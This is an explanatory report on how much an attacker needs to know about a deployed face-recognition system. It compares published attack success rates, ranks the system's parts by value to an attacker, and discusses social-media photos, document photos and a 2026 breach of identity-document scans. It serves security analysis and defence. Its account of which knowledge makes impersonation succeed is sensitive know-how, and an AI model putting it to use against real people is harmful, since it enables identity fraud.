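# What an Attacker Can Learn About a Deployed Face-Recognition System, and How Cloud Hosting and Commercial APIs Expose It

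## The parts of a face-recognition system and what it means to know one

Face recognition automatically matches a face, in front of a camera or in a photograph, to a person already on file. Phones use it to unlock, banks to confirm payments, airports to move passengers through gates, and police forces to identify suspects. *SoK*, a survey by Wenger, Shan and colleagues of tools that help people avoid recognition, puts the number of Americans in the FBI's face database at nearly 200 million.

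Today's face-recognition systems use neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. These networks make mistakes, and an impostor can provoke some of these mistakes on purpose. The impostor's success depends largely on what they know about the network and the records and checks around it.

### One login, from camera to decision

When a customer logs in to a banking app with their face, the phone's camera records a picture or a short video. Software finds the face in the frame, cuts it out, and turns and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. Accuracy depends on this alignment. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

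Most systems that guard anything valuable also run a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is seeing a live person and not a photo, a mask or a replayed video. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online logins, require such a check wherever a face is used to prove identity. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one as a service. According to its page *Detecting face liveness*, the user takes a short video selfie while following prompts, and the service returns a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the person is live. It also returns one frame of the video, which can be used for the face comparison. *UiAs* (2026) describes a liveness check that bounces radio waves and sound off the face instead of using the camera. Whichever method is used, an impostor must also get past the recognition model, so a mask that passes the liveness check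 must still match the right person's face.

That model then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. It has been trained to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. When the customer signed up, a step called enrolment, the same model computed an embedding from a first photograph, and the bank stored it as the customer's template. At login the system compares the new embedding with the template and lets the customer in if the two are close enough.

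This is verification, in which the customer claims to be a certain person and the system makes one comparison to test the claim. In identification, the system has no claim to test, so it compares the new face with everyone on file and reports the closest match, if any is close enough. The search function that AWS documents works this way, taking a photograph and searching a stored collection of faces. Identification creates more chances for a false match because it makes more comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. A stranger who tries to pass as one particular customer then has a one in 10,000 chance of success, but a search for the same stranger among 10,000 enrolled people will produce, on average, one false match.

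### The acceptance rule

"Close enough" has an exact meaning. The system computes a distance between the two embeddings and applies this rule:

accept if distance(new embedding, template) ≤ threshold

The threshold is the largest distance that the system still accepts as the same person. For the distance, many systems start from the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as arrows in a space of 512 dimensions. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. One common way to turn it into a distance between 0 and 1 is

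distance = (1 − cosine) / 2

*A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this scale and reports a threshold of 0.2967 for FaceNet. The paper prints the formula with a plus sign, which would make it a measure of similarity, but its results fit only a minus sign. At this threshold, the system accepts two photographs as the same person when the cosine between their embeddings is above about 0.41. For example, it accepts a pair with a cosine of 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.20, and rejects a pair with a cosine of 0.3, which gives a distance of 0.35.

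A threshold means little unless the reader also knows the model and the scale. Wang and colleagues report a threshold of 0.4146 for InsightFace, another widely used model, so a distance of 0.35 would count as a match there but not under FaceNet, whose threshold is 0.2967. Some papers omit the division by two, which doubles FaceNet's threshold to 0.5934. Commercial services often report similarity instead of distance, so a higher score means a closer match. By default, AWS returns only matches that score at least 80%, but the customer can change this setting.

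No two pictures of a face are identical, so a very strict threshold locks out real customers, while a loose one lets in strangers. NIST requires a false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, of at most one in 10,000. Wang and colleagues report a FaceNet threshold of 0.2967 together with an equal error rate of 1.20%, the error rate at the setting where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. That is about 120 false matches in 10,000 comparisons between different people. The two figures come from different conditions, but a system that meets the NIST standard would almost certainly need a stricter threshold than 0.2967, and attack results from the looser setting may overstate an attacker's success against such a system.

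The false match rate also describes only strangers who show their own face and make no effort to look like someone else. NIST warns that it does not account for active impersonation.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker who makes an effort can look for four things, which Wang and colleagues rank by how hard they are to get.

The enrolment database holds the templates or images of the people on file, with their identities. A defence module is any component that detects or cleans manipulated input, such as the liveness check or a filter against adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd, but the model matches them to the wrong face. The model weights are the learned numbers that determine what the recognition model computes. A target image is any photograph of the victim that the attacker works from. It may be the enrolled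 image, which is the exact photograph used to make the victim's template, or another picture of the same person.

The enrolment database seldom overlaps with the data that trained the model, though both consist of faces and people call both "the database". Apple trained the networks behind Face ID, the face unlock on its phones, on more than a billion images. Apple's *Facial matching security* says these came from studies with the participants' consent. The enrolled data on any one phone describe the face of its user, who probably took part in none of those studies. In larger systems the sources differ too. Wenger and colleagues trace training images to academic collections, company data and social media, and enrolled images to sources such as passport and driving-licence records, though some operators also take enrolled images from the web. Someone who stole the training data would learn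 something about how the model was made, but not who is enrolled in the system.

"Obtaining" one of these components can also mean different things. An attacker may have a copy of the model, which they can run themselves and whose weights they can inspect. Or they may know the design, such as the architecture and training method, but not the weights. FaceNet's design has been public for years, but knowing it does not give anyone the weights that a particular bank has trained. An attacker may also be able to query the model by sending in images and getting back a full embedding, a score, or just a yes or no.

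An attacker can query a model without having a copy of it or knowing its design, as with Amazon's recognition service. Anyone with an account can send it pairs of photographs and get back a similarity score for each pair, for a small fee per request. The buyer never receives the weights, and Paik and Hwang (2026) point out in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that even the formula behind the score is secret. Yet if a company has built its login on the same service, the buyer is querying the same model the login uses, without ever having touched the company's own system or its templates.

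Querying the model therefore differs from querying the login. NIST tells operators with a liveness check to allow no more than ten failed attempts in a row before imposing delays, and no more than 100 in total before switching face login off. A paying customer of the supplier faces no such limit and can send as many queries as they can afford. However, only the login compares a face with the victim's actual template.

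The distinction also applies to defences and stored data. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), a study of systems that scramble faces before storing them, considers an employee who can access the scrambled data and run the scrambling function on new pictures but cannot see how the function works. The employee has a copy of the data and can query the function, but does not know the design of either.

### White, grey and black box

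Researchers reduce these differences to three labels. As Wang and colleagues use them, a white-box attacker knows the model and has the victim's enrolled image. A grey-box attacker knows the model but has only a different photograph of the victim. A black-box attacker does not know the model, though Wang and colleagues add that black-box attacks still need the enrolled image. They count having that image as "knowledge of the database", which is much less than having a copy of everyone's records.

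Other authors define these terms differently. NIST (2025), in a general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses white box only for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Black box means little or no knowledge, perhaps with the ability to send queries, and grey box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. These definitions don't mention the enrolled image, because most machine-learning systems have nothing like it. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, have no grey-box category, and under their definitions Wang and colleagues' grey-box attacker, who knows the model completely, would count as white box. Kilany and Mahfouz include the defences in what a white-box attacker knows. They also add a "semi-white" attacker, who needs the model only while training a second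 program that produces adversarial examples.

"Black box" is the loosest of the three terms. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, use it for an attacker who can only send images to the model and see the results. *LBFTI* (2026), a paper on template inversion (rebuilding a usable face image from a stored template), uses it for an attacker who can obtain full embeddings for any picture and already holds the victim's template, leaked from the enrolment database. At the other extreme, *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) assumes a "no-box" attacker, who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it. Such an attacker has to rely on weaknesses that many models share, usually by preparing the image on a substitute model that the attacker owns. Comparing "black-box" success rates across papers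 is therefore risky, because one attack may require a prior database breach and another may not.

### Where the parts run

Who is in a position to copy, study or query a component depends on where it sits, and three layouts are common.

In the first, everything runs on the user's device. An iPhone projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face, captures a depth map and an infrared image, and sends both to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the phone's hardware. According to Apple, the phone computes a mathematical representation of the face there and compares it with the enrolled one. Apple says that this data never leaves the phone or goes into backups, and that the phone discards the face images as soon as it has computed the representation. A thief who got into the Enclave would therefore find one person's templates but no enrolled image. Face ID also updates the stored templates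 as the user's face changes, so they come to differ from the original enrolment. NIST recommends comparison on the device because a central system offers more scope for large-scale attacks.

The second layout puts the system on servers that the organisation owns or rents from a cloud host, a company such as Google that runs the machines while the customer runs the software. Wang and colleagues note that the model, the database and the defences may share one server or be spread over several, in which case an attacker may have to break into each one separately. Renting may also give other parties access to the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB 2024) examined a plan in which an airline keeps encrypted templates in the cloud and uses them to identify passengers at airport checkpoints. The templates could stay there for as long as a passenger has an account, and the board observed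 that several parties might have access to them, possibly including providers outside Europe. The organisation may not have built the model itself. Training a good one takes millions of labelled faces, and Wenger and colleagues report that many companies and government agencies buy or license a finished model instead, so copies of the same model may be running elsewhere.

In the third layout, the organisation has no model. It sends images to an API supplier, a company that runs the recognition model and sells the results. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel one program uses to send requests to another.) AWS says that its machines find the face, straighten it, compute the embedding and return a similarity score. If the customer wants to search a whole collection, the supplier stores that too, as embeddings rather than pictures. The customer controls little more than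 the threshold and what happens after a match.

Real systems mix the three. For instance, NIST lets the liveness check run either on the phone or centrally, so a bank could check liveness on the customer's phone, buy the comparison from a supplier and keep its account records on rented machines. An attacker would then face the staff and security of three organisations, but might need to get past only one.

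## The published ranking and what each piece of knowledge is worth

Different attacks need different parts of a face-recognition system. Before ranking the parts, Wang and colleagues list what an impostor must have for each kind of attack, including their own, which they call MTADV. It produces adversarial examples, and it can make one picture pass as several people or at several systems. Simplified, their list looks like this:

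| Attack | Model | Enrolled image | Defence | Target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | needed | needed | not considered | needed |
| Grey box | needed | not needed | not considered | needed |
| Black box | not needed | needed | not considered | needed |
| MTADV against chosen users | needed | not needed | not considered | needed |
| MTADV against any user | needed | not needed | not considered | not needed |
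| MTADV against a defended system | needed | not needed | needed | needed |

Wang and colleagues label the enrolled-image column "database", but their ranking is about how hard it is to steal the database itself.

### The argument in six premises

The ranking puts the database as the hardest component to get, then the defence, then the model, then the target image. The argument for it fills a single paragraph and rests on six premises:

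1. The model, the database and any defence may run on separate servers, and an attacker would probably need separate access to each.
2. The database has to be on the production server, the machine that handles real logins, and only system engineers and database administrators can reach it there.
3. The model and the defence are program code, so the development team sees them too, and that team may belong to an outside contractor.
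4. Public models and commercial recognition APIs are plentiful, but no defence has become standard. Defences are therefore more likely to be custom-made, which makes them harder to get than models.
5. Any photograph of the target will do, unless the attack needs the enrolled image.
6. A cloud host or API supplier may know the modules completely, "even the token", which is probably the secret that some systems use to scramble templates.

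Under premises 2 and 3, the database ranks above the model and the defence because fewer people can reach it. Premise 4 is the reason for ranking the defence and the model separately, and premise 5 is the reason for ranking the photograph last. The separate servers in premise 1 don't support any particular order, but if everything shares one server, a single break-in might yield all of it. Premise 6 weakens premise 2, because when a supplier stores the enrolled faces for its customer, as AWS does for customers who search a collection, people other than the customer's own engineers may be able to reach them.

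The ranking rests on reasoning about how companies usually arrange their systems. Wang and colleagues did not survey operators, count breaches or try to obtain a component. The ranking also suits their attack, MTADV, which needs the model but not the database, and so looks most practical if databases are hard to steal and models are easy to obtain. They conclude that this order makes MTADV more widely usable.

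This reasoning started in an earlier paper from the same group, *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers were answering critics who called white-box attacks unrealistic for assuming full knowledge of the system. They argued that an attack without the database avoids much of this criticism, because pretrained versions of well-known models are public and an attacker who cannot get the true model can train a substitute. The ranking may still be right, but it is not a measurement.

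In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI systems, in many industries, what outsiders were allowed to access. For 75.5% the model was closed to outsiders, and for 7.7% it was public. Only 4.1% described a system where an outsider could both see the model and submit inputs, which a white-box attack on a running system requires. 34.6% described a system where an outsider could submit inputs, whether or not they could see the model. The survey covered permitted access, not theft, and did not ask about enrolment databases or defences, so it cannot confirm or refute the ranking. But it does suggest that most companies don't leave their models open to outsiders.

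Under CEN's *European requirements for biometric products*, a working draft from the European standards committee, security evaluators grade information by how closely the developer guards it. Information that subcontractors receive under a non-disclosure agreement adds two points to the difficulty of devising an attack, and information that only a few people can see, inside a highly secured infrastructure, adds six. Evaluators also add points for time, expertise, equipment and access to the product, and an attack needs 40 in total to reach the top level. They score access to the victim's face separately, and the draft lists an ordinary two-dimensional face image among the samples that are easy to collect, which agrees with the bottom of Wang and colleagues' ranking. But a component has no fixed rank under this scheme, because a model that a company gives its contractors is easier to get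 than one it keeps to a small team.

### Stealing a model or replacing it

Before Premise 4, Wang and colleagues discuss who can reach a component on the company's machines. Premise 4, that models are easier to get than defences, is about what anyone can download or rent. A public model is the company's model only if the company runs it unchanged. Otherwise the attacker has a substitute, and must hope that a picture made to fool the substitute will also fool the company's model.

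In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents said they take someone else's model and train it further on their own data, while 24.3% said they use no outside model. When a company trains a public model further, the resulting model is related to the public one but not identical to it.

This also explains an apparent disagreement. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that attackers can use white-box attacks in practice, because designers usually keep their models' parameters private. They mean the designer's own parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues also count anything that might substitute for them.

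The difference matters because MTADV does not work with a substitute model. Wang and colleagues say it is not applicable to the black-box setting, and their success rates for it assume that the attacker has the exact model. They also report that a picture which gets into one system can get into a second at least 91.7% of the time, but the attacker had to know both models because the picture was prepared against both at once. The ranking is based on how easily an attacker can get some model, which may not be the exact one that these success rates require.

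### What the enrolled image is worth

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues took 1,580 photographs from one collection of faces and paired them with 1,580 target photographs from another. They changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range, too little for a person to notice. Then they compared the result with the photograph the attacker had worked from (the white-box case) and with other photographs of the same person (the grey-box case). Against CurricularFace, one of the most accurate of the published models, five attacks did as follows:

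| Attack | Success with the enrolled image | Success without it | Distance from the target image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 11.32% | 0.4259 |
| CW | 99.81% | 10.75% | 0.4277 |
| PGD | 100% | 16.50% | 0.4184 |
| SGADV | 100% | 94.86% | 0.0802 |
| MTADV | 100% | 94.88% | 0.0794 |

DeepFool, CW and PGD are standard attacks on image classifiers in general. SGADV comes from the group's 2022 paper. The standard attacks depend almost entirely on having the enrolled image, while SGADV and MTADV depend on it very little.

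The last column shows why. The three standard attacks stop improving the picture once the system would accept it, so they all ended up just inside CurricularFace's threshold, which was 0.4278 in these tests. SGADV and MTADV continue until the picture gets no closer to the target.

A short calculation shows what this does when the enrolled image is a different photograph. With distance = (1 − cosine) / 2, CurricularFace accepts any pair whose cosine is above about 0.14. A PGD picture has a cosine of about 0.16 with the target image, and an MTADV picture about 0.84. Suppose that the target image and the enrolled image, two ordinary photographs of the same person, have a cosine of 0.6. If the altered picture and the enrolled image differ from the target image in unrelated directions, a reasonable simplification in 512 dimensions, then their cosine with each other is the product of the two:

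PGD: 0.16 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so the system rejects it

MTADV: 0.84 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50, so the system accepts it

On the same assumption, PGD would succeed only if the two photographs of the victim had a cosine similarity of almost 0.9, which is much higher than two different photographs of the same person usually have. MTADV would need only about 0.17, slightly more than the 0.14 a real customer needs to be accepted.

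In 2022, Wang and colleagues made a rougher estimate that a standard attack would succeed half the time. They assumed that the distance between the attack's picture and the enrolled image was equally likely to be any value up to twice the threshold. In their experiment, the success rate was 17.28%.

The calculation also explains a regularity in the MTADV results. For each of the three models they tested, the grey-box success rate and the system's own equal error rate add up to about 100%:

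| Model | Grey-box success | Equal error rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.74% | 1.20% | 99.94% |
| InsightFace | 93.23% | 6.23% | 99.46% |
| CurricularFace | 94.88% | 4.41% | 99.29% |

The equal error rate reflects how often the system rejects genuine customers as well as how often it accepts strangers. The model places an MTADV picture so close to the target image that the system rejects it almost only when it would also reject a genuine photograph of the victim. FaceNet rejects genuine photographs 1.20% of the time, so it rejects MTADV pictures about as often.

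Wang and colleagues conclude that no attack of this kind could do much better. A stricter threshold doesn't help the operator much. It lowers the attack's success rate, but their curves show that it also locks out genuine users.

The enrolled image is therefore worth 83.5 percentage points to an attacker using PGD, but between one and seven to an attacker using MTADV, depending on the model. The value of a piece of knowledge depends on the attacker's method as well as on the system.

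### What knowing the defence is worth

The gap for the defence is large even with the better attack. Wang and colleagues tested two filters that clean each picture before the recognition model receives it. DiffPure does this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. PIN uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it.

SGADV succeeded every time without a filter, 19.71% of the time with PIN, and 5% of the time with DiffPure. The system with DiffPure also had an equal error rate of 5%, so the altered pictures were accepted no more often than strangers showing their own faces.

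Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the filter. MTADV treats the filter as another model to fool and adjusts the picture until it works against the filter and the recognition model together. Success rose to 94.97% against PIN and 98.4% against DiffPure. Knowing the defence therefore added about 75 percentage points against PIN and 93 against DiffPure, far more than the enrolled image added to the same attack.

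These figures cover only attackers who either ignore the filter or know it exactly. Many real attackers would be somewhere in between, perhaps suspecting a filter without knowing which, and the experiment did not test that case. The filters also make the system less accurate. Its equal error rate was 0.35% without a filter, 5% with DiffPure and 10.31% with PIN. At PIN's rate, a bank would turn away about one genuine customer in ten, so it would probably soon drop the filter and lose any protection that came from keeping its design secret.

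### What a photograph of the target is worth

MTADV can also work without a target image. Wang and colleagues built an "average face" from photographs of 50 people and tried it on 108 others. Across their tests, the face matched 15.83% to 39.44% of them against InsightFace, 2.87% to 24.17% against CurricularFace, and 0% to 7.31% against FaceNet.

Any face matches a few strangers by accident, so these results should be compared with the rate of accidental matches. At the settings Wang and colleagues used, InsightFace accepts about 6% of strangers and FaceNet about 1%. The best average face did roughly six times better than chance against each system. But four of the eight FaceNet results were below 1.20%, so an impostor might have done as well with an unaltered photograph of anybody. Using ten photographs of each contributor instead of one usually helped, and an attacker can find such photographs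 in public research collections.

Wang and colleagues attribute InsightFace's weakness to its higher threshold. The NIST limit would require a stricter threshold, at which the average face would presumably match fewer people.

Even the best of these results is well below the 93% to 99% that MTADV achieves with an ordinary photograph of the victim. An attacker using the average face also can't choose the victim. That may not matter to someone who wants to open any account, but it makes the method nearly useless against a particular person.

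### What the model is worth

The MTADV experiments cannot show how much access to the model helps an attacker, because the attacker always has it. The closest available test is a comparison with the sibling attack, a black-box method from 2023. The sibling attack reached 97.6% against FaceNet, while MTADV, with the real model and the enrolled image, reached 100%. By those figures, the true weights add only 2.4 points. But Wang and colleagues copied the sibling attack's figure from the paper that introduced it, because its code was not available. The sibling attack also changed the picture more visibly, scoring 0.626 to MTADV's 0.855 on a scale where 1 means identical to the original.

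Attackers with a substitute model had much less success in a competition at IJCB 2025, a biometrics conference. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers prepared 220,000 impersonation attempts on a public ArcFace model, without using the competing teams' models. They then ran the attempts against systems the teams had built to resist attack. The organisers chose this black-box setting because many deployed systems are closed APIs or proprietary software.

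The winning team ran a FaceNet model and blurred each picture slightly before recognition. One type of attack succeeded against it in 6.10% of attempts and another in 19.84%. The same types of attack succeeded against the runner-up in 10.86% and 13.87% of attempts, but that system had an equal error rate of 12.90% on unaltered pictures. The attacks therefore seem to have fooled the runner-up little or no more often than a stranger's unaltered picture would, though the comparison is rough because the rates may not come from the same threshold.

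The missing model may not be the main reason for these low rates. The attackers also lacked knowledge of the defences, and Wang and colleagues found that a filter alone can cut success from 100% to 5%. In addition, the organisers used existing attack methods without adapting them to the entries. The value of the true weights remains very uncertain, because a good substitute almost matched them in one case and mostly failed in the other.

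Newer attacks tend to assume that the attacker has a substitute model. For example, *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method, assumes no access to the target system and instead prepares its images on three other models, since images that fool all three may also fool the target.

An attacker may also know something about a model without having a copy of it. In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues distinguished between knowing the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and knowing its training data. They built substitute models using one, both or neither, and measured how well pictures made with these substitutes fooled the real model.

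Knowing the architecture usually helped the attacker much more than knowing the training data. In one test, Tong and colleagues digitally added patterned stickers to faces to avoid recognition. Against FaceNet, this worked 92% of the time for an attacker who knew the architecture, but only 1% of the time for one who knew only the training data, the same as for one who knew neither. In an impersonation test against a small ArcFace model, the attacker succeeded 69% of the time with the architecture and 25% with the training data.

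Tong and colleagues made each of these systems by further training a public pretrained model, and the systems could recognise only 100 people, all of whom were in the training data. A substitute with the right architecture therefore probably began from the same public weights as its target. If so, the tests partly measure the benefit of sharing a pretrained model, not just the benefit of knowing the target's architecture.

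Their tests on systems that compare embeddings, as a bank login does, avoid some of this problem. Pictures made on one FaceNet model fooled another, trained on different data, 94% of the time. Among ArcFace models with the same training data but different architectures, the rate was only around 50%. So the architecture seems to matter in its own right, though not always. In one of the 100-person systems, an attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data, and combined four other architectures instead, succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 81% for an attacker who knew the right architecture.

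Most of these figures are for avoiding recognition, which is easier than impersonation because any wrong answer is enough. Tremoço and colleagues saw the same difference in 2025. Attacks that only had to prevent a match succeeded against the winning entry in 14% to 82% of attempts, depending on the method. In *FACESEC*, when attackers knew neither the architecture nor the training data, the success rates for impersonation with glasses, stickers or a patterned mask were mostly below 10% against systems that compare embeddings.

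### Hard to get and valuable to have

The ranking orders the components by how hard they are to get, which is quite different from how much each one helps in the experiments. The database is ranked hardest to get, yet one enrolled image from it adds at most seven points to the success rate of an attacker who has MTADV, the model and an ordinary photograph. Without the photograph, which is ranked easiest, the same attacker's success rate against FaceNet falls from almost 99% to 7% or less. Only the defence is both hard to get, by Wang and colleagues' reasoning, and very useful to the attacker in their tests.

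A component can matter even if the ranking leaves it out. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the exact recognition model but not the software that finds and crops the face. They tested seven public face detectors. In the worst pairing, where the attacker had prepared for one detector and the system used another, success fell from 100% to 22%. These attacks aimed to avoid recognition, so the figures may not apply to impersonation. Preparing the picture for several detectors and resizing methods at once recovered part of the loss. The attacker could download all the detectors for free but did not know which one the system used.

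Value also depends on what the attacker already has and how many people they want to impersonate. An attacker who wants to enter one account and has found the owner's photograph online gains little from the enrolment database under MTADV. Entering every account would require a photograph of every customer, and a database that keeps the enrolled images contains them all, sorted by name.

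## Photographs of the target person

Wang and colleagues rank the target image as the easiest component to get because, under premise 5, any photograph of the victim will do unless the attack needs the enrolled image. In practice, an attacker may need one of three grades of picture. The lowest is any photo of the target, such as a holiday snapshot. The middle grade is a photo with the sharpness, pose and lighting that a particular attack requires, and some attacks require many such photos. The highest is the enrolled image itself.

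### Photos that anyone can find

An attacker can find a photo of most people in a few minutes. People post pictures of themselves, and their friends, employers and sports clubs post more. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of face authentication systems under OSNFD attacks*, tested whether such pictures could fool a face login. OSNFD is their abbreviation for the disclosure of faces through online social networks. They collected pictures that 74 people aged 19 to 35, most of them students, had shared online, and tried them on six face-login products.

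On average, 77% of the participants were vulnerable to an attack that used their own shared pictures. The figure was about 93% for products on phones and tablets and 64% for products on laptops. Li and colleagues point out that phone products usually tolerate more variation, because people expect to unlock a phone anywhere.

The researchers also tested the products' liveness checks. With these switched on, only 18.8% of the pictures worked, but 73.3% of the participants were still vulnerable, since an attacker needs only one picture that works. If each picture had an independent 18.8% chance, six pictures would be enough to give the attacker good odds:

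1 − 0.812⁶ ≈ 0.71

NIST's limit of ten failed attempts in a row would not prevent that. But one person's photos probably tend to succeed or fail together, so a real attacker would need more than six on average.

These products are old, and their liveness checks were weak. Some only looked for a blink, and most of the popular products came with the check switched off. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a modern liveness check would perform, but they do show that pictures people share for fun often contain enough of the face to match a template. For people who post pictures of themselves, premise 5 looks right about the lowest grade.

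### When any photo is not enough

How good a picture must be depends on the attack. For MTADV, any picture in which the system would recognise the victim is good enough. That probably rules out many group shots, and pictures in which sunglasses cover the eyes.

Li and colleagues found that the quality of the pictures mattered more than the number. Resolution, make-up, covered eyes and lighting most affected whether a picture worked. They also noticed that people often edit pictures before posting them, sometimes enough to change the features a recognition system relies on.

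Another experiment shows how much a better photo can add. In *Virtual U*, Xu and Price (2016) built virtual-reality models of people's faces from their public photos to defeat liveness checks. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Say Facial Recognition Not Foolproof*, models made from online photos fooled four of five commercial login products, with success rates between 55% and 85%. Models made from new indoor headshots that the researchers took of the same people fooled all five products every time, a gain of 15 to 45 percentage points against the first four.

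Some attacks need far more than one good photograph. In *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018) attacked commercial systems without having their models or querying them beforehand. They trained a substitute model with extra pictures of the attacker and the victim so it would imitate the commercial model closely for those two faces. This raised the success rate for impersonation from 11% to 62%. They put the computing cost at about $10,000 and assume that the attacker can get thousands of pictures of the victim.

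Photographs can therefore partly make up for a missing model, but the attacker needs a great many. An actor or a politician may have thousands of pictures online, but most people do not. For such an attack, downloading a public model would usually be easier than collecting the photographs, which reverses their order in the ranking. For attacks that need only one clear picture of the face, photographs are probably still the easiest thing to obtain for most targets.

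### Hard cases

Some people have almost no public photos. Tang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could follow such a person and record video. This is possible, but the attacker has to be near the victim, risks being noticed, and has to start again for each new victim. A criminal abroad who wants to enter thousands of accounts cannot use this method.

An attacker may also not know whose photograph to get. A company's website may name the staff who can open its doors, but outsiders seldom know who is on a police watch list or who banks where. Suppose an attacker has photographs of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have accounts at the target bank. Even if the method works 95% of the time on real customers, fewer than 5% of the 1,000 photographs will get the attacker in. Photographs are easy to find, but the list of enrolled people is part of the enrolment database, which Wang and colleagues rank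 as the hardest component to get. An attack that needs no target image avoids this problem but succeeds much less often.

Other systems enrol people from a new picture, such as a selfie taken inside a banking app, which stays private unless the database leaks. This protects well against the standard attacks but hardly at all against MTADV, which barely needs the enrolled image. The type of camera may matter more. Apple's Face ID works from a depth map and an infrared image, and an ordinary photograph contains neither, so even a sharp portrait from the web is not suitable for attacking a system of that kind.

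### Document photos as enrolled images

Organisations that have never met an applicant have no template to compare them with. Many therefore ask for a picture of a passport or driving licence along with a selfie, and compare the two faces. The document photo then serves as the enrolled image, and many people outside the organisation may have handled that photo.

In 2022 the IRS, the US tax agency, planned to make taxpayers upload a picture of a driving licence, state identity card or passport as part of a face-recognition check (Common Dreams, 2022). It dropped the requirement after lawmakers objected, but kept a selfie as an option. New applicants still had to sign up through one of two identity services (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). One of these, Login.gov, already gave access to 200 websites run by 28 federal agencies. If a face check protects such an account, an impostor who passes it once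 may be able to use many services.

An attacker can also reuse a licence photo. It can be the enrolled image at every organisation that accepts the licence, whereas a selfie taken to enrol at one bank is the enrolled image only there. The licence photo usually stays the same for years, until the holder renews.

The accuracy of the attacker's copy depends on where the system gets the document photo. If the applicant uploads it, an impostor with a stolen scan has the exact file the system will use. If the system reads the photo from a passport's chip or requests it from the issuing authority, the stolen scan is a copy with its own glare and blur. According to the calculation in the previous section, PGD, a standard attack, needs a cosine similarity of almost 0.9 between the target image and the enrolled image. Two copies of one portrait might well be that similar, but Wang and colleagues did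 not test scanned documents.

### The IDScan.net breach

On 1 September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported on KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that a new dark-web service called Nexus was selling scans of US and Canadian identity documents. Krebs traced the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for other businesses. According to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026), staff at a car-rental desk, an entertainment venue or a cannabis shop scan a visitor's document, and IDScan.net stores the scan in its cloud and uses it to verify later scans.

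IDScan.net has since confirmed a breach, in a filing to the Illinois attorney general and in its own *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026). What it has confirmed is much less than what the seller advertised:

| | Confirmed by IDScan.net | Checked by KrebsOnSecurity | Claimed by the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Access from 4 April to 2 September 2026 | Nearly 400,000 more licences listed within 24 hours | Continuous copying for over a year |
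| Scale | 13 to 15 million people, as a preliminary estimate | Krebs's own licence and those of nine friends and relatives | Documents of more than 170 million people, including 153 million driving licences |
| Contents | Possibly names, contact details, birth dates and document numbers | Scans of the front and back of licences, though some records had no photos | Also 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards |

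The two estimates of scale differ by a factor of more than ten. An empty search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records, which agrees with the advertised total. But the seller ran the site and could have padded the results, and a person might appear more than once if several businesses scanned their licence. IDScan.net's estimate is no more reliable. The company said it had not seen the complete set because full access required payment, and Whittaker notes that it did not explain how it reached its figure.

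It is also uncertain how long the theft lasted. The scan of Krebs's licence dates from June 2025, when he rented a car from Hertz, ten months before the company says the intruder got in. The intruder could still have copied it in 2026, because IDScan.net keeps old scans. The company has become more definite about the breach itself. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company said in its first notice only that an outsider "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information. In the version of 29 September, the company says that an outsider did gain access to part of its cloud.

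For face recognition, the important question is how many photographs leaked, and nobody outside the company has counted them. The company's notice does not list images among the affected data, but Krebs saw them, so some leaked. An expert quoted by Whittaker called this probably the largest database of facial images ever breached. That may be right, depending on how many of the records include a photo.

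Nexus went offline shortly after Krebs's report, and it is unclear who still has copies of the data. IDScan.net says it knows of no misuse.

### What the scans are worth to an impostor

A licence photo is close to what most attacks need. The person faces the camera in even light with their eyes uncovered, conditions that Li and colleagues found important. Its main weakness is low resolution, because the printed portrait is small. Krebs's record also held infrared and ultraviolet scans of the card. These might help a forger pass a check on the document itself, but they add nothing to a comparison of faces.

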